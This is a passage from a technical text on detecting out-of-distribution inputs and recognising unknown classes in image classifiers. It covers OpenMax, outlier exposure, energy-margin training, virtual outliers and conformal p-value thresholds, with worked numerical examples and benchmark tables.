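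The last column shows why this is not a reliable way to build detectors. If the OOD inputs come from the other side, the "better" detector is almost always wrong, while the exact model does equally well in both cases. An accurate density model may still be a reasonable choice when nothing is known about the OOD inputs, but making it more accurate does not necessarily improve detection.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, the model behind the Mahalanobis detector, to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, and then gradually replaced the mixture's covariance with the identity matrix. As they did, the mixture fit the ID data less well but got steadily better at detecting classes outside ImageNet. They also trained flows of several sizes on photographs of faces and tested them against CIFAR-10. The flows with the poorest fit detected badly, but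 beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the fit improved.

A Diffusion Transformer, a much newer image generator, was trained on ImageNet and tested using its diffusion loss as the score. This loss measures how well the model removes noise from a picture and approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on textures. The model often restored noisy textures accurately, even though it had never trained on the texture collection.

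### Why good reconstruction does not mean a familiar input

Researchers used autoencoders to score novelty by reconstruction error before they used diffusion models. An autoencoder compresses an input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) explains that a network that has learned to compress only ID inputs should rebuild other inputs poorly. A similar test with a diffusion model adds noise to the input, uses the model to remove it, and measures the remaining error.

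In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove that this error can be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, even with the best possible denoiser for the ID data. They split the average OOD error minus the average ID error into two parts. The first is the extra error from using a denoiser designed for other data, which is never negative. The second is the difference in how inherently hard the two kinds of input are to denoise, which can be negative enough to outweigh the first.

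A Gaussian example shows the reversal. Let ID inputs have mean 0 and variance 4, let OOD inputs have mean 0 and variance 0.25, and add noise with variance 1. The best ID denoiser multiplies the noisy value by $4/(4+1) = 0.8$, which gives an input $x$ an expected squared error of $0.04x^2 + 0.64$. The average error is 0.80 for ID inputs and 0.65 for OOD inputs. A denoiser designed for the OOD inputs would reduce their error to 0.20. Using the ID denoiser therefore adds 0.45 to the OOD error, which is less than the 0.60 difference between the lowest average errors achievable for ID and OOD inputs. As with the house numbers, the OOD data have the same mean as the ID data and a smaller variance.

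DUO adds a second score, which measures how strongly features inside the denoiser respond to tiny changes in the noisy picture. It standardises both scores on held-out ID pictures and takes a weighted sum. Other diffusion-based detectors from 2026 measure the curvature of the learned density or the uncertainty that remains after denoising. EigenScore, which measures the remaining uncertainty, was the strongest earlier method on the main test of 12 dataset pairs. Javid and colleagues report that DUO improved average AUROC by about 6 points over the strongest earlier methods and ran more than 30 times faster than EigenScore.

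Measuring sensitivity does not always help either. In the Gaussian example, the denoiser multiplies every input by 0.8, so its output is equally sensitive everywhere and the second score would add nothing. Real denoisers respond differently to different pictures, but DUO still has to choose which layer to measure. It picks the layer that best separates ID pictures from their rotated and flipped copies. This requires no OOD samples, but it assumes that a layer sensitive to rotation will also respond to the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

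## Recognising that an input belongs to none of the known classes

In open-set recognition, a system must assign each input to one of $K$ known classes or answer "none of these", and some of the classes it meets in use were absent from its training data. A density model, by contrast, scores inputs without regard to the classifier's list of classes. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. One of its examples is a biologist who wants to recognise a single species of fish. Every other object the camera might capture is a potential negative, and nobody can collect examples of them all.

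### Open space risk

Open space is the part of the feature space that is far from any known example. Scheirer and colleagues argue that the training data give no good basis for labelling an input there. They define open space risk as the share of a class's region that lies in open space:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, $S_o$ is a very large ball around the training data, and $O$ is the open space inside that ball. An open-set method minimises this risk plus a weighted measure of its errors on the training data.

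A linear classifier for "dog" draws a flat boundary and labels everything on one side of it a dog. Suppose that in two dimensions all the training examples lie in a disc of radius 1 centred on a point on the boundary. The "dog" half of a disc of radius 10 with the same centre has 100 times the area of the "dog" half of the small disc, so 99% of it is open space, with no training examples. In $d$ dimensions this fraction is $1 - (1/10)^d$, and it tends to 1 as the outer ball grows. A wide margin between the known classes doesn't help, because it only affects where the boundary runs between them. The classifier labels any raccoon on the "dog" side a dog, however far it is from any real dog. Softmax classifiers have the same problem, because their logits are linear in the features.

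Scheirer and colleagues proposed adding a second boundary parallel to the first, so that only the slab between them counts as "dog". A slab of thickness 1 fills about 6% of the large disc in the example, compared with 50% for the half-disc, and its share tends to zero as the disc grows. But the slab is still unbounded along its length, and about 92% of it is open space. Lowering that percentage requires a region bounded in every direction, such as the points within some distance of the class mean.

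### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applied this idea to deep networks by replacing the softmax layer with a layer called OpenMax. OpenMax uses the pattern of the logits as well as their size. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish, but not that of "baseball". If the logit for "hammerhead" is high and those for the related classes are not, the picture may belong to none of the known classes.

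The first two steps happen once, after training:

1. Take the training examples that the network classifies correctly, and average the logit vectors of each class $j$ to get a mean $\mu_j$.
2. Measure how far each of these examples is from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances in each class (the 20 largest in the main experiment). Its cumulative form, $F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-((d-\tau_j)/\lambda_j)^{\kappa_j}}$, estimates the probability that an input at distance $d$ is an outlier for class $j$. Below $\tau_j$ it is zero.
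3. For a new input, rank the classes by logit and measure the distance to the mean of each of the top $\alpha$ classes. Remove a share $\frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F(d)$ of the logit of the class in rank $i$, so that the leading class can lose the most.
4. Add up the removed amounts and use the total as the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all $K+1$ logits. Abstain if "unknown" comes first or if the leading probability is below a threshold.

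(The published pseudocode prints $e^{-(\dots)}$ where the text describes the cumulative distribution, and Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, repeat the formula. Anyone who implements it literally will penalise typical inputs and spare distant ones.)

Suppose a network is trained to recognise dogs, cats and horses, with its logits in that order. The mean logits are (10, 5, 1) for dogs, (5, 8, 1) for cats and (2, 1, 10) for horses. Let $\alpha = 3$, and let every class have $\tau = 2$, $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\kappa = 2$.

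| | Photograph of a dog | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (9, 5, 1) | (10, 1, 4) |
| Softmax | 98.2% dog | 99.7% dog |
| Distance from the dog mean | 1 | 5 |
| Share removed from "dog" | 0% | 65% |
| Share removed from the second class | 33% (cat) | 33% (horse) |
| Revised logits | (9, 3.4, 1) | (3.5, 1, 2.7) |
| Logit of "unknown" | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| OpenMax | 99.5% dog | 98.2% unknown |

The aeroplane has a higher softmax probability and a higher maximum logit than the dog, so either score would rank it as more familiar. But dogs usually raise the "cat" logit too, and the aeroplane doesn't. At distance 5, $F$ is $1 - e^{-4} = 0.98$, and the factor for the first rank is 2/3, so "dog" loses 65% of its logit of 10. "Horse" loses a third of its logit of 4, and the third-ranked class never loses anything.

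A fox with logits of (8, 5, 1), however, lies at distance 2 from the dog mean, so OpenMax does not reduce its "dog" logit and accepts it as a dog with 98.7% confidence. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that the method is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is a fine-grained variant of a known one. They also prove that a threshold on the "unknown" probability limits open space risk, but distance in their proof is between logit vectors, so the result offers no protection against a strange picture whose logits resemble a dog's.

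The main test of OpenMax used AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 showed known classes, 15,000 showed classes from an earlier edition of ImageNet that its organisers had since dropped, and 15,000 were "fooling" images, which are meaningless to people but which networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. This figure overstates how well OpenMax handles ordinary new classes, because half of the unknown images were fooling images, which it was very good at rejecting.

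Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more images from known classes. OpenMax also often rejected ImageNet photographs that the network had misclassified, especially those with several objects, such as a lizard and a jeep. These rejections help a system avoid errors, although nothing in the photographs belongs to a new class.

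### Does a better classifier reject better?

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested whether specialised methods were needed. The researchers trained a small network on some of the classes in a dataset and used the rest as unknowns, for example six classes of CIFAR-10 against the other four. They repeated this on five splits per dataset with MSP and two versions of ARPL, a leading method that learns points in feature space to represent "not this class". Across datasets and methods, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for separating known from unknown classes.

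They then tested networks of many designs, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, on two sets of 1,000 other categories. The correlation was 0.88 for categories close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer rejected unknown classes better than its accuracy predicted, but it had seen some of those categories in pretraining, so they were not new to it.

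If accuracy and rejection improve together, ordinary ways of making a classifier more accurate should also help it reject. Vaze and colleagues trained for longer, varied the training images more and improved the learning-rate schedule. They also replaced MSP with the maximum logit. The table gives AUROC on three of their six benchmarks. "CIFAR+50" has four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet has 20 known and 180 unknown classes.

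| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, earlier published figure | 67.7% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
| MSP, better training | 90.1% | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6% | 96.5% | 83.0% |
| ARPL with generated samples, as published | 91.0% | 95.1% | 78.2% |
| The same, better training | 93.9% | 96.7% | 82.5% |

Most of the improvement came from better training, and changing the score added a little. The earlier baseline had been trained for only 30 passes through the data, so researchers had been comparing their methods with a poorly trained classifier. With better training for both, the maximum logit and ARPL differed by 0.03 points on average over the six benchmarks.

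Vaze and colleagues explain the link through the length of the feature vectors. Longer features widen the gap between the right logit and the others, which lowers the training loss, so features of the known classes grow during training. On examples that the network finds hard, long features would make a wrong answer costlier, and they stay shorter. New classes tend to behave like hard examples. In a small CIFAR-10 network, known and unknown classes began with features of similar length, and those of the known classes then grew much more. (Müller and Hein's results on larger networks are a warning against assuming this pattern everywhere.)

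### Benchmarks that isolate new classes

A network trained to classify aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries might reject a bee because it has learned what vehicles are, or because photographs of bees have different colours and backgrounds. Results on CIFAR+50 cannot show which explanation is right. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which three of the four datasets are each limited to variants of birds, cars or aircraft. In the bird dataset, the network learns 100 species and has to reject others. Every photograph is labelled for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and an unknown species counts as hard if it shares many of these attributes with a known one.

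The maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3% on easy bird species and 79.3% on hard ones, 90.7% and 82.3% on aircraft, and 78.7% and 72.8% on ImageNet. ARPL did worse on birds and aircraft and slightly better on ImageNet. The unknown classes' similarity to the known ones mattered far more than their number. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, whereas switching from the easy set to the hard one lowered it by 5 to 6. This counts against "openness", an older measure of difficulty from Scheirer and colleagues that depends only on how many classes appear in training and testing.

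A high correlation between accuracy and AUROC shows that more accurate networks tend to be better at separating known from unknown inputs, but it does not show that any of them does so well. Five networks with accuracies of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% and AUROCs of 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64% would have a perfect correlation, yet the best of them would rank the unknown input above the known one in 36% of pairs. The bird classifier labelled 86.2% of known birds correctly, but it got about one pair in five wrong on the harder species. It is sensible to choose the more accurate of two similar networks, but its accuracy is not enough reason to trust its refusals.

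### Which errors count

OOD detection and open-set recognition differ in how they treat covariate shift and misclassified inputs from known classes. Under covariate shift, an OOD detector may get credit for rejecting a darkened photograph of a dog, whereas an open-set system should still label it a dog. If a system accepts a cat but labels it a dog, open-set recognition counts this as an error, but the OOD detection metrics AUROC and FPR95 count it as a success because the cat is in-distribution.

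*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two rates. The correct classification rate is the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. The false positive rate, as in FPR95, is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. In the earlier ten-picture example, a threshold just below 0.88 accepts four of the five ID pictures and one of the five OOD pictures. If the classifier had called the dog that scored 0.94 a cat, the correct classification rate would be 60% instead of 80%, while AUROC would remain at 84%.

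This pair of rates still doesn't capture the benefit of withholding a wrong answer on a known input. A misclassified known input lowers the correct classification rate by the same amount whether the system accepts or declines it.

Bisgin and colleagues combined three ways of training a ResNet-50 with five ways of scoring its outputs and tested all 15 combinations on three divisions of ImageNet. The table shows results for three of the scoring methods on networks with ordinary training. In the easy division, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown ones include vehicles and food. In the hard division, the known and unknown classes are similar. The last two columns give the correct classification rate when the system accepts 1% or 10% of unknown inputs.

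| Division and score | AUROC | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, MSP | 88.1% | 31.9% | 55.0% |
| Easy, maximum logit | 96.9% | 50.3% | 65.6% |
| Easy, OpenMax | 92.0% | 55.4% | 61.6% |
| Hard, MSP | 80.1% | none | 54.0% |
| Hard, maximum logit | 83.6% | 21.1% | 51.9% |
| Hard, OpenMax | 81.0% | none | 54.6% |

The maximum logit has the best AUROC in both divisions, which seems to support the conclusion of Vaze and colleagues. But OpenMax lets through more correct answers than the maximum logit in the easy division when the system may accept only 1% of unknown inputs, and MSP does so in the hard division at 10%. "None" means that no threshold achieved a rate that low, because too many unknown inputs had a probability that the computer could not distinguish from 1. Logits are not capped at 1, so the maximum logit still allows a strict threshold, although the system then answers only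 about a fifth of the known inputs correctly.

Where known and unknown classes were similar, none of the 15 combinations was clearly best, and Bisgin and colleagues found that no technique was a worthwhile improvement over plain MSP. Training with an explicit "other" class did not change this. The best settings for OpenMax also varied with the training method and with how the classes were divided into known and unknown, so a designer has to tune it again for each new dataset, using some extra classes as stand-ins for the unknown ones.

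## Training the model on examples of unfamiliar data

Someone tuning OpenMax can use extra classes as stand-ins for unknown ones. A designer who controls the training can also train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on these stand-ins. Training on cats and dogs alone doesn't push a classifier to learn what distinguishes aeroplanes from pets, but adding aeroplanes to the training data does. This is useful only if what the classifier learns carries over to other unfamiliar inputs that arrive later, such as teapots and lorries.

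### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers on their usual labelled examples together with an auxiliary set of unlabelled outliers. For a training example $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x').$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when the model gives the outlier a probability of $1/K$ for every class, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (0.5 for images). If the aeroplane is in the auxiliary set, the model's 91% for "dog" is 41 points above the target of 50%, so training pushes the "dog" logit down and the "cat" logit up by equal amounts.

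Let $p(x)$ be the density of the training inputs and $a(x)$ that of the auxiliary outliers. A network flexible enough to minimise the loss exactly would give class $k$ the probability

$$\frac{p(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \lambda\, a(x)/K}{p(x) + \lambda\, a(x)},$$

where $P(k \mid x)$ is the true frequency of class $k$ among training inputs like $x$. Take two classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and an input that always has the label "dog" in the training data. Confidence is 98.8% where training inputs are 20 times as dense as outliers, 83.3% where the two are equally dense, and 54.5% where outliers are 20 times as dense.

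The best detector ranks inputs by $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the density of the real OOD data and $p(x)$ is the density of the training data. A density model of the training data estimates only $p(x)$. Outlier exposure provides a ratio, but it uses the density of the auxiliary data, $a(x)$, in place of the unknown $q(x)$. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the auxiliary data as a surrogate for the real OOD data. The loss has no direct influence on the network where $a(x)$ and $p(x)$ are both practically zero, which probably explains why the outlier-exposed network in Rashid and colleagues' tests accepted all of the scaled noise.

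The table gives the average AUROC of MSP before and after fine-tuning, over eight or nine OOD test sets for each classifier. (Hendrycks and colleagues also report FPR95, but they treat outliers as the positives, so their figures are not comparable with most others.)

| Classifier trained on | Auxiliary outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
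| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Text classifiers also improved. One that labels film reviews as positive or negative went from 61.6% to 89.3% after exposure to sentences from Wikipedia. Outlier exposure also partly fixed a generative density model trained on CIFAR-10. The model's AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 test pictures rose from 15.8% to 75.8% after it was fine-tuned to give auxiliary pictures a lower likelihood.

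The method barely improved detection on some near OOD tests, which the averages don't show. The CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose from 75.4% to 75.7%, and the Places365 classifier's AUROC against 69 other kinds of scene rose from 61.5% to 63.1%.

### What made an auxiliary set useful

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. The house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis and photographed letters. Variety mattered more than resemblance. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from CIFAR-100, its average precision (a measure that, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare outliers are) rose from 78.5% with 10 outlier classes to 85.1% with 30, and further classes added little. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 images from the 80 million did almost as well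 as the larger sample.

Outliers that are too easy to detect make poor training examples. When the researchers used training images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly after they processed the outliers to look more like the training text. Without this step, a network can minimise the loss by relying on superficial differences in formatting. Concentrating on the hardest outliers improved detection on the hardest test cases but made the detector slightly worse on noise.

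Mukhoti and colleagues also found close outliers useful. They exposed CIFAR-100 classifiers to different outlier sets and tested them on Tiny ImageNet, which none of the classifiers had seen as outliers. Classifiers exposed to artificially generated near OOD images did better.

To keep test images out of the auxiliary outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images and the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K. They chose $\lambda$ using noise and altered training images, such as pictures cut into 16 shuffled pieces, rather than the test outliers. But similar images could remain in the auxiliary data. A set of 80 million web images surely contains textures and rooms, two of the "unseen" test categories. Training with auxiliary outliers raised the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC against other ImageNet classes from 72.8% to 97.9%, but those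 outliers came from the same parent collection as the test images. So although the test images were new to the network, and sometimes their classes were too, the network had sometimes trained on outliers of the same general type.

### Noise and its worst-case neighbours

Hein and colleagues, whose theorem shows that confidence can approach 100% far from the training data, preferred to choose outliers without assuming what unfamiliar data the model would encounter. Half of their outliers were training images with the pixels shuffled, and half were random noise. They blurred both to add some smooth structure, then restored the contrast. Their method, CEDA ("confidence enhancing data augmentation"), trains the network on equal numbers of outliers and ordinary training images, and penalises its highest class probability on the outliers.

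A network can become unsure about the sampled noise images yet remain confident about images very close to them. ACET, "adversarial confidence enhancing training", therefore adds a search. For each noise image, it takes 40 small steps towards higher confidence, never moving a pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trains on the image it reaches. The search makes training about as expensive as standard adversarial training. These are the FPR95 figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

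| OOD inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| House numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |

ACET is valuable if someone might deliberately search for inputs that fool the model. Neither ACET nor CEDA helped with ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things, but both helped greatly with images of house numbers, perhaps because these are smooth and simple like the blurred noise. Test error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 8.9% with CEDA and fell slightly to 8.4% with ACET.

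### Energy margins

Outlier exposure depends only on the class probabilities, so it leaves the overall level of the logits free, as ordinary training does. Liu and colleagues fix the level by training on the energy $E$ itself. Their extra loss is

$$\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2,$$

and for CIFAR-10 the best margins were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. In terms of negative energy, the loss asks for at least 23 on training examples and at most 5 on outliers. A training image with a negative energy of 11.2 would incur a penalty of $11.8^2$, or about 139, and an outlier with 7.1 a penalty of only $2.1^2$, or 4.4. Anything beyond its margin incurs none.

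With the same auxiliary images and training schedule, this lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.6% and 58.1%. Some of the advantage may come from the score. The outlier-exposed networks used MSP, but Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that a score based on all the class probabilities works better after outlier exposure. Each figure also comes from a single fine-tuning run. Test error hardly changed, going from 5.2% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100.

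Training on outliers does not always work better than applying a detection method to the original network. Mahalanobis distance on the original CIFAR-100 network had an average FPR95 of 54.0%, lower than that of outlier exposure.

### Outliers made from the model's own features

*VOS* (2022), short for "virtual outlier synthesis", avoids the need to collect and clean outlier data. It estimates how the features of each class are distributed, draws artificial feature vectors from the unlikely parts of that distribution, and trains the model to be more uncertain about them than about real examples. Suppose a class follows a Gaussian with its mean at (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, as in the Mahalanobis example. The rarest 1% of draws have squared Mahalanobis distances above 9.2, so they lie outside an ellipse that passes through about (6.1, 0) and (0, 1.5).

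The method also suits object detectors, which label several things in one scene. A street photograph may contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects, so the whole image cannot serve as an outlier. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports that VOS lowered FPR95 for object detectors by up to 9.4 points compared with the best earlier method.

Virtual outliers can only surround the classes as the network represents them. If the network already represents a fox with the features of a typical dog, the fox falls inside the outliers surrounding the dog class.

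Synthetic outliers have worked less well than real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compared real outliers with images from a generator trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the generated images raised average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning with real, varied outliers then raised it to 97.2%.

### An "other" class

The classifier could have a third class, "other", instead of spreading its probability over cats and dogs. If the auxiliary outliers serve as training examples of that class, the ideal probability of "other" is $\lambda a(x)/(p(x) + \lambda a(x))$, which depends on the same ratio of densities as before. One advantage over MSP is that a photograph of a cat and a dog together, which gets a low MSP because both labels fit, need not get a high probability of "other".

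Experimental results on adding a reject class conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than ordinary classifiers, even after outlier exposure. But Rashid and colleagues found that an ordinary extra class did better than outlier exposure on realistic images.

The examples chosen for the "other" class probably matter more than the form of the class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unfamiliar, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network had not been trained to separate porcupines from other small animals.

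Li and colleagues conclude that the examples of "other" must share some structure and represent the inputs the model will receive. They consider this unrealistic in many cases, such as autonomous driving, where each surprise is different. The objection is weaker where designers can predict most of the unfamiliar inputs. The owners of a food classifier can collect the selfies and the pictures of pets and receipts that people upload, and a detector that rejects these is useful even if it misses a rarer kind of picture.

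### The cost in accuracy

A classifier that learns to be unsure about many kinds of picture may become unsure about pictures it should recognise. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using small ImageNet pictures as outliers. They tested both under covariate shift, using photographs of the same classes from two other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It also lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10 points.

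Accuracy depends only on the top-ranked class, so lower confidence alone cannot explain this loss. The choice of outliers may explain part of it. Both of the other collections draw on ImageNet, so a network that learned to assign low confidence to anything resembling a shrunken ImageNet photograph would do the same for the dog images in those collections. This cannot explain the errors on the damaged CIFAR-10 images.

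*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) offers a more general explanation. It proves that, for detectors based on MSP, reducing the outlier loss raises a lower bound on the error under covariate shift. The conflict is strongest when the network represents the new classes and the shifted images similarly, because training it to be uncertain about one then also affects its predictions on the other.

Li and colleagues also found a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary test images, but this does not always happen. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised a CIFAR-10 network's error only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Those figures do not measure accuracy on shifted images, so a designer who checks only the usual test set could miss most of the loss.

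### When a few outliers are enough

Some tasks need few outliers for training. In the one-versus-rest test, a detector learns a single class, such as aeroplanes, and has to reject all others. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate one ImageNet class from random photographs of other things. With 64 such photographs, the classifier beat the best earlier method, which had an AUROC of 85.7%. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) needed about 256 to beat a newer method with an AUROC of 91.6%.

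Ruff and colleagues suggest that each photograph is informative because it contains structure at many scales, from outlines to fine texture. In support of this, performance dropped quickly when they blurred the outliers even a little.

Liznerski and colleagues reduced the number of outlier images used in training to one. The best single image gave an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, using a method that also pulls the normal examples together in feature space. But they found that image by searching for the highest score on the test set, which a designer cannot do. With an ordinary classifier, the average ranged from 75.5% with the best image to 26.3% with the worst, far below the 50% expected by chance.

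These results do not carry over to every task. When the normal data consisted of many classes instead of one, the detectors needed more outliers. Random photographs reveal little about what a damaged screw looks like, and they hardly helped to find defects in manufactured parts. AUROC on that task was about 66% to 70%, compared with about 99% for a method designed for it.

### Choosing and auditing the auxiliary data

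1. **Start with the inputs you expect.** Collect real examples of known nuisances from the place where the model will run. Add a broad, realistic set to cover the rest, and favour more types over more images of each type.

2. **Remove overlaps with the known classes.** The harm depends on how many classes there are. Suppose 1% of the auxiliary pictures show ordinary dogs and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If dogs make up half of the training data, the ideal confidence on a dog falls only to 99.5%. If "dog" is one of 1,000 equally common classes, it falls to about 17%. Search by category as well as for duplicate files, and look at a sample by eye.

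3. **Remove superficial differences.** Give both sets the same resolution, cropping and compression. Then process some held-out training-class pictures in exactly the way you processed the outliers. If their scores drop, the network is detecting the processing.

4. **Hold out whole types of outlier.** A random split puts cups in both training and testing. Keep every container, or every animal, out of the auxiliary set and test on that group, then repeat with another. Use some held-out groups to choose $\lambda$ or the energy margins, and save others for the final test.

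5. **Check accuracy under mild shift.** Before training, list the changes the model should tolerate, such as dim light or a different camera. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that covariate shift ranges from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, so the list should exclude changes that ought to trigger a refusal. Compare the new network with the old one on the listed changes, counting both wrong answers and correct answers that the detector would now withhold. If the losses outweigh the gain on the held-out outliers, keep the original network and use a post-hoc score.

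## Setting the threshold and deciding when to abstain

Whatever the score and however the network was trained, the model abstains only once someone has fixed a threshold. The usual procedure needs only ID data:

1. Set aside ID examples that played no part in training the network or fitting the score. Networks tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, so a threshold based on those would reject too many new ones.
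2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, meaning the share of ID inputs that the detector may wrongly flag as unfamiliar.
3. Score the held-out examples and put the threshold at the matching quantile. For a rate of 5%, about 5% of the held-out scores should lie below it.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) bases the choice of false-alarm rate on the consequences of acting on a false alarm, and warns that too many false alarms cause alert fatigue. If a radiologist can re-read 20 of a clinic's 1,000 daily scans, the false-alarm rate has to be below 2%, because unfamiliar scans will take up some of those 20 re-reads.

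### Ranking a score among held-out scores

The conformal version of this procedure replaces the raw score with a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it for $n$ held-out scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ as

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose the held-out set is the five ID pictures from the earlier table, with scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.62. Two of them score no higher than the aeroplane's 0.91, so the aeroplane's p-value is (2 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.5. The random noise scores below all five, so its p-value is 1/6, the lowest possible with five examples. To flag anything at the 5% level, a designer needs at least 19 held-out examples, and at the 1% level at least 99.

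Suppose a new ID input is exchangeable with the $n$ held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$, so the chance that its p-value is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any scoring method, however poor, and any kind of model, including a language model with a narrow training set.

The guarantee doesn't cover OOD inputs. A detector that ignores the picture and gives it a random score satisfies the guarantee but catches only 5% of OOD inputs. Designers can bound the share of missed cases when they have examples of what they want to catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for a fire alarm. The same approach doesn't work for OOD inputs to a cat-and-dog classifier, because nobody has a representative sample of everything that isn't a cat or a dog.

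The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over the held-out sets a designer might have drawn. With 99 held-out examples, a designer's actual rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a rate of 7% would not be unusual. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues point out that this matters to a company that buys one expensive dataset and keeps relying on it, since an unlucky draw affects every later decision. They construct more cautious p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of such companies, though using them sometimes means catching fewer outliers.

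A threshold with the correct overall false-alarm rate can still have different rates for different groups of inputs. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, give an example with equal numbers of small and large objects. The distance scores of ID objects follow a Gaussian with variance 1, whose mean is 10 for small objects and 0 for large ones. The scores of OOD objects are shifted up by 2 in both groups. A single threshold with a 5% overall false-alarm rate rejects 10% of small ID objects and no large ones. It catches 76% of small OOD objects but no large ones. Using a separate threshold for each size, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, catches 64% of the OOD objects in each group.

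Their own detector ranks each object only against ID objects that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the edge of the image. It gave a p-value of 0.002 to a giraffe that the network had labelled a horse with 96% confidence. Grouping reference examples this way would also suit a pet classifier that receives both daytime and night-time photographs, as long as the time of day is known for each photograph and there are enough held-out examples of both kinds. But exchangeability is easily violated. Lee, Park and Kang caution that objects in the same image are not independent, and that reference objects from the training images may not be exchangeable with new ones.

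### Most alarms can be false

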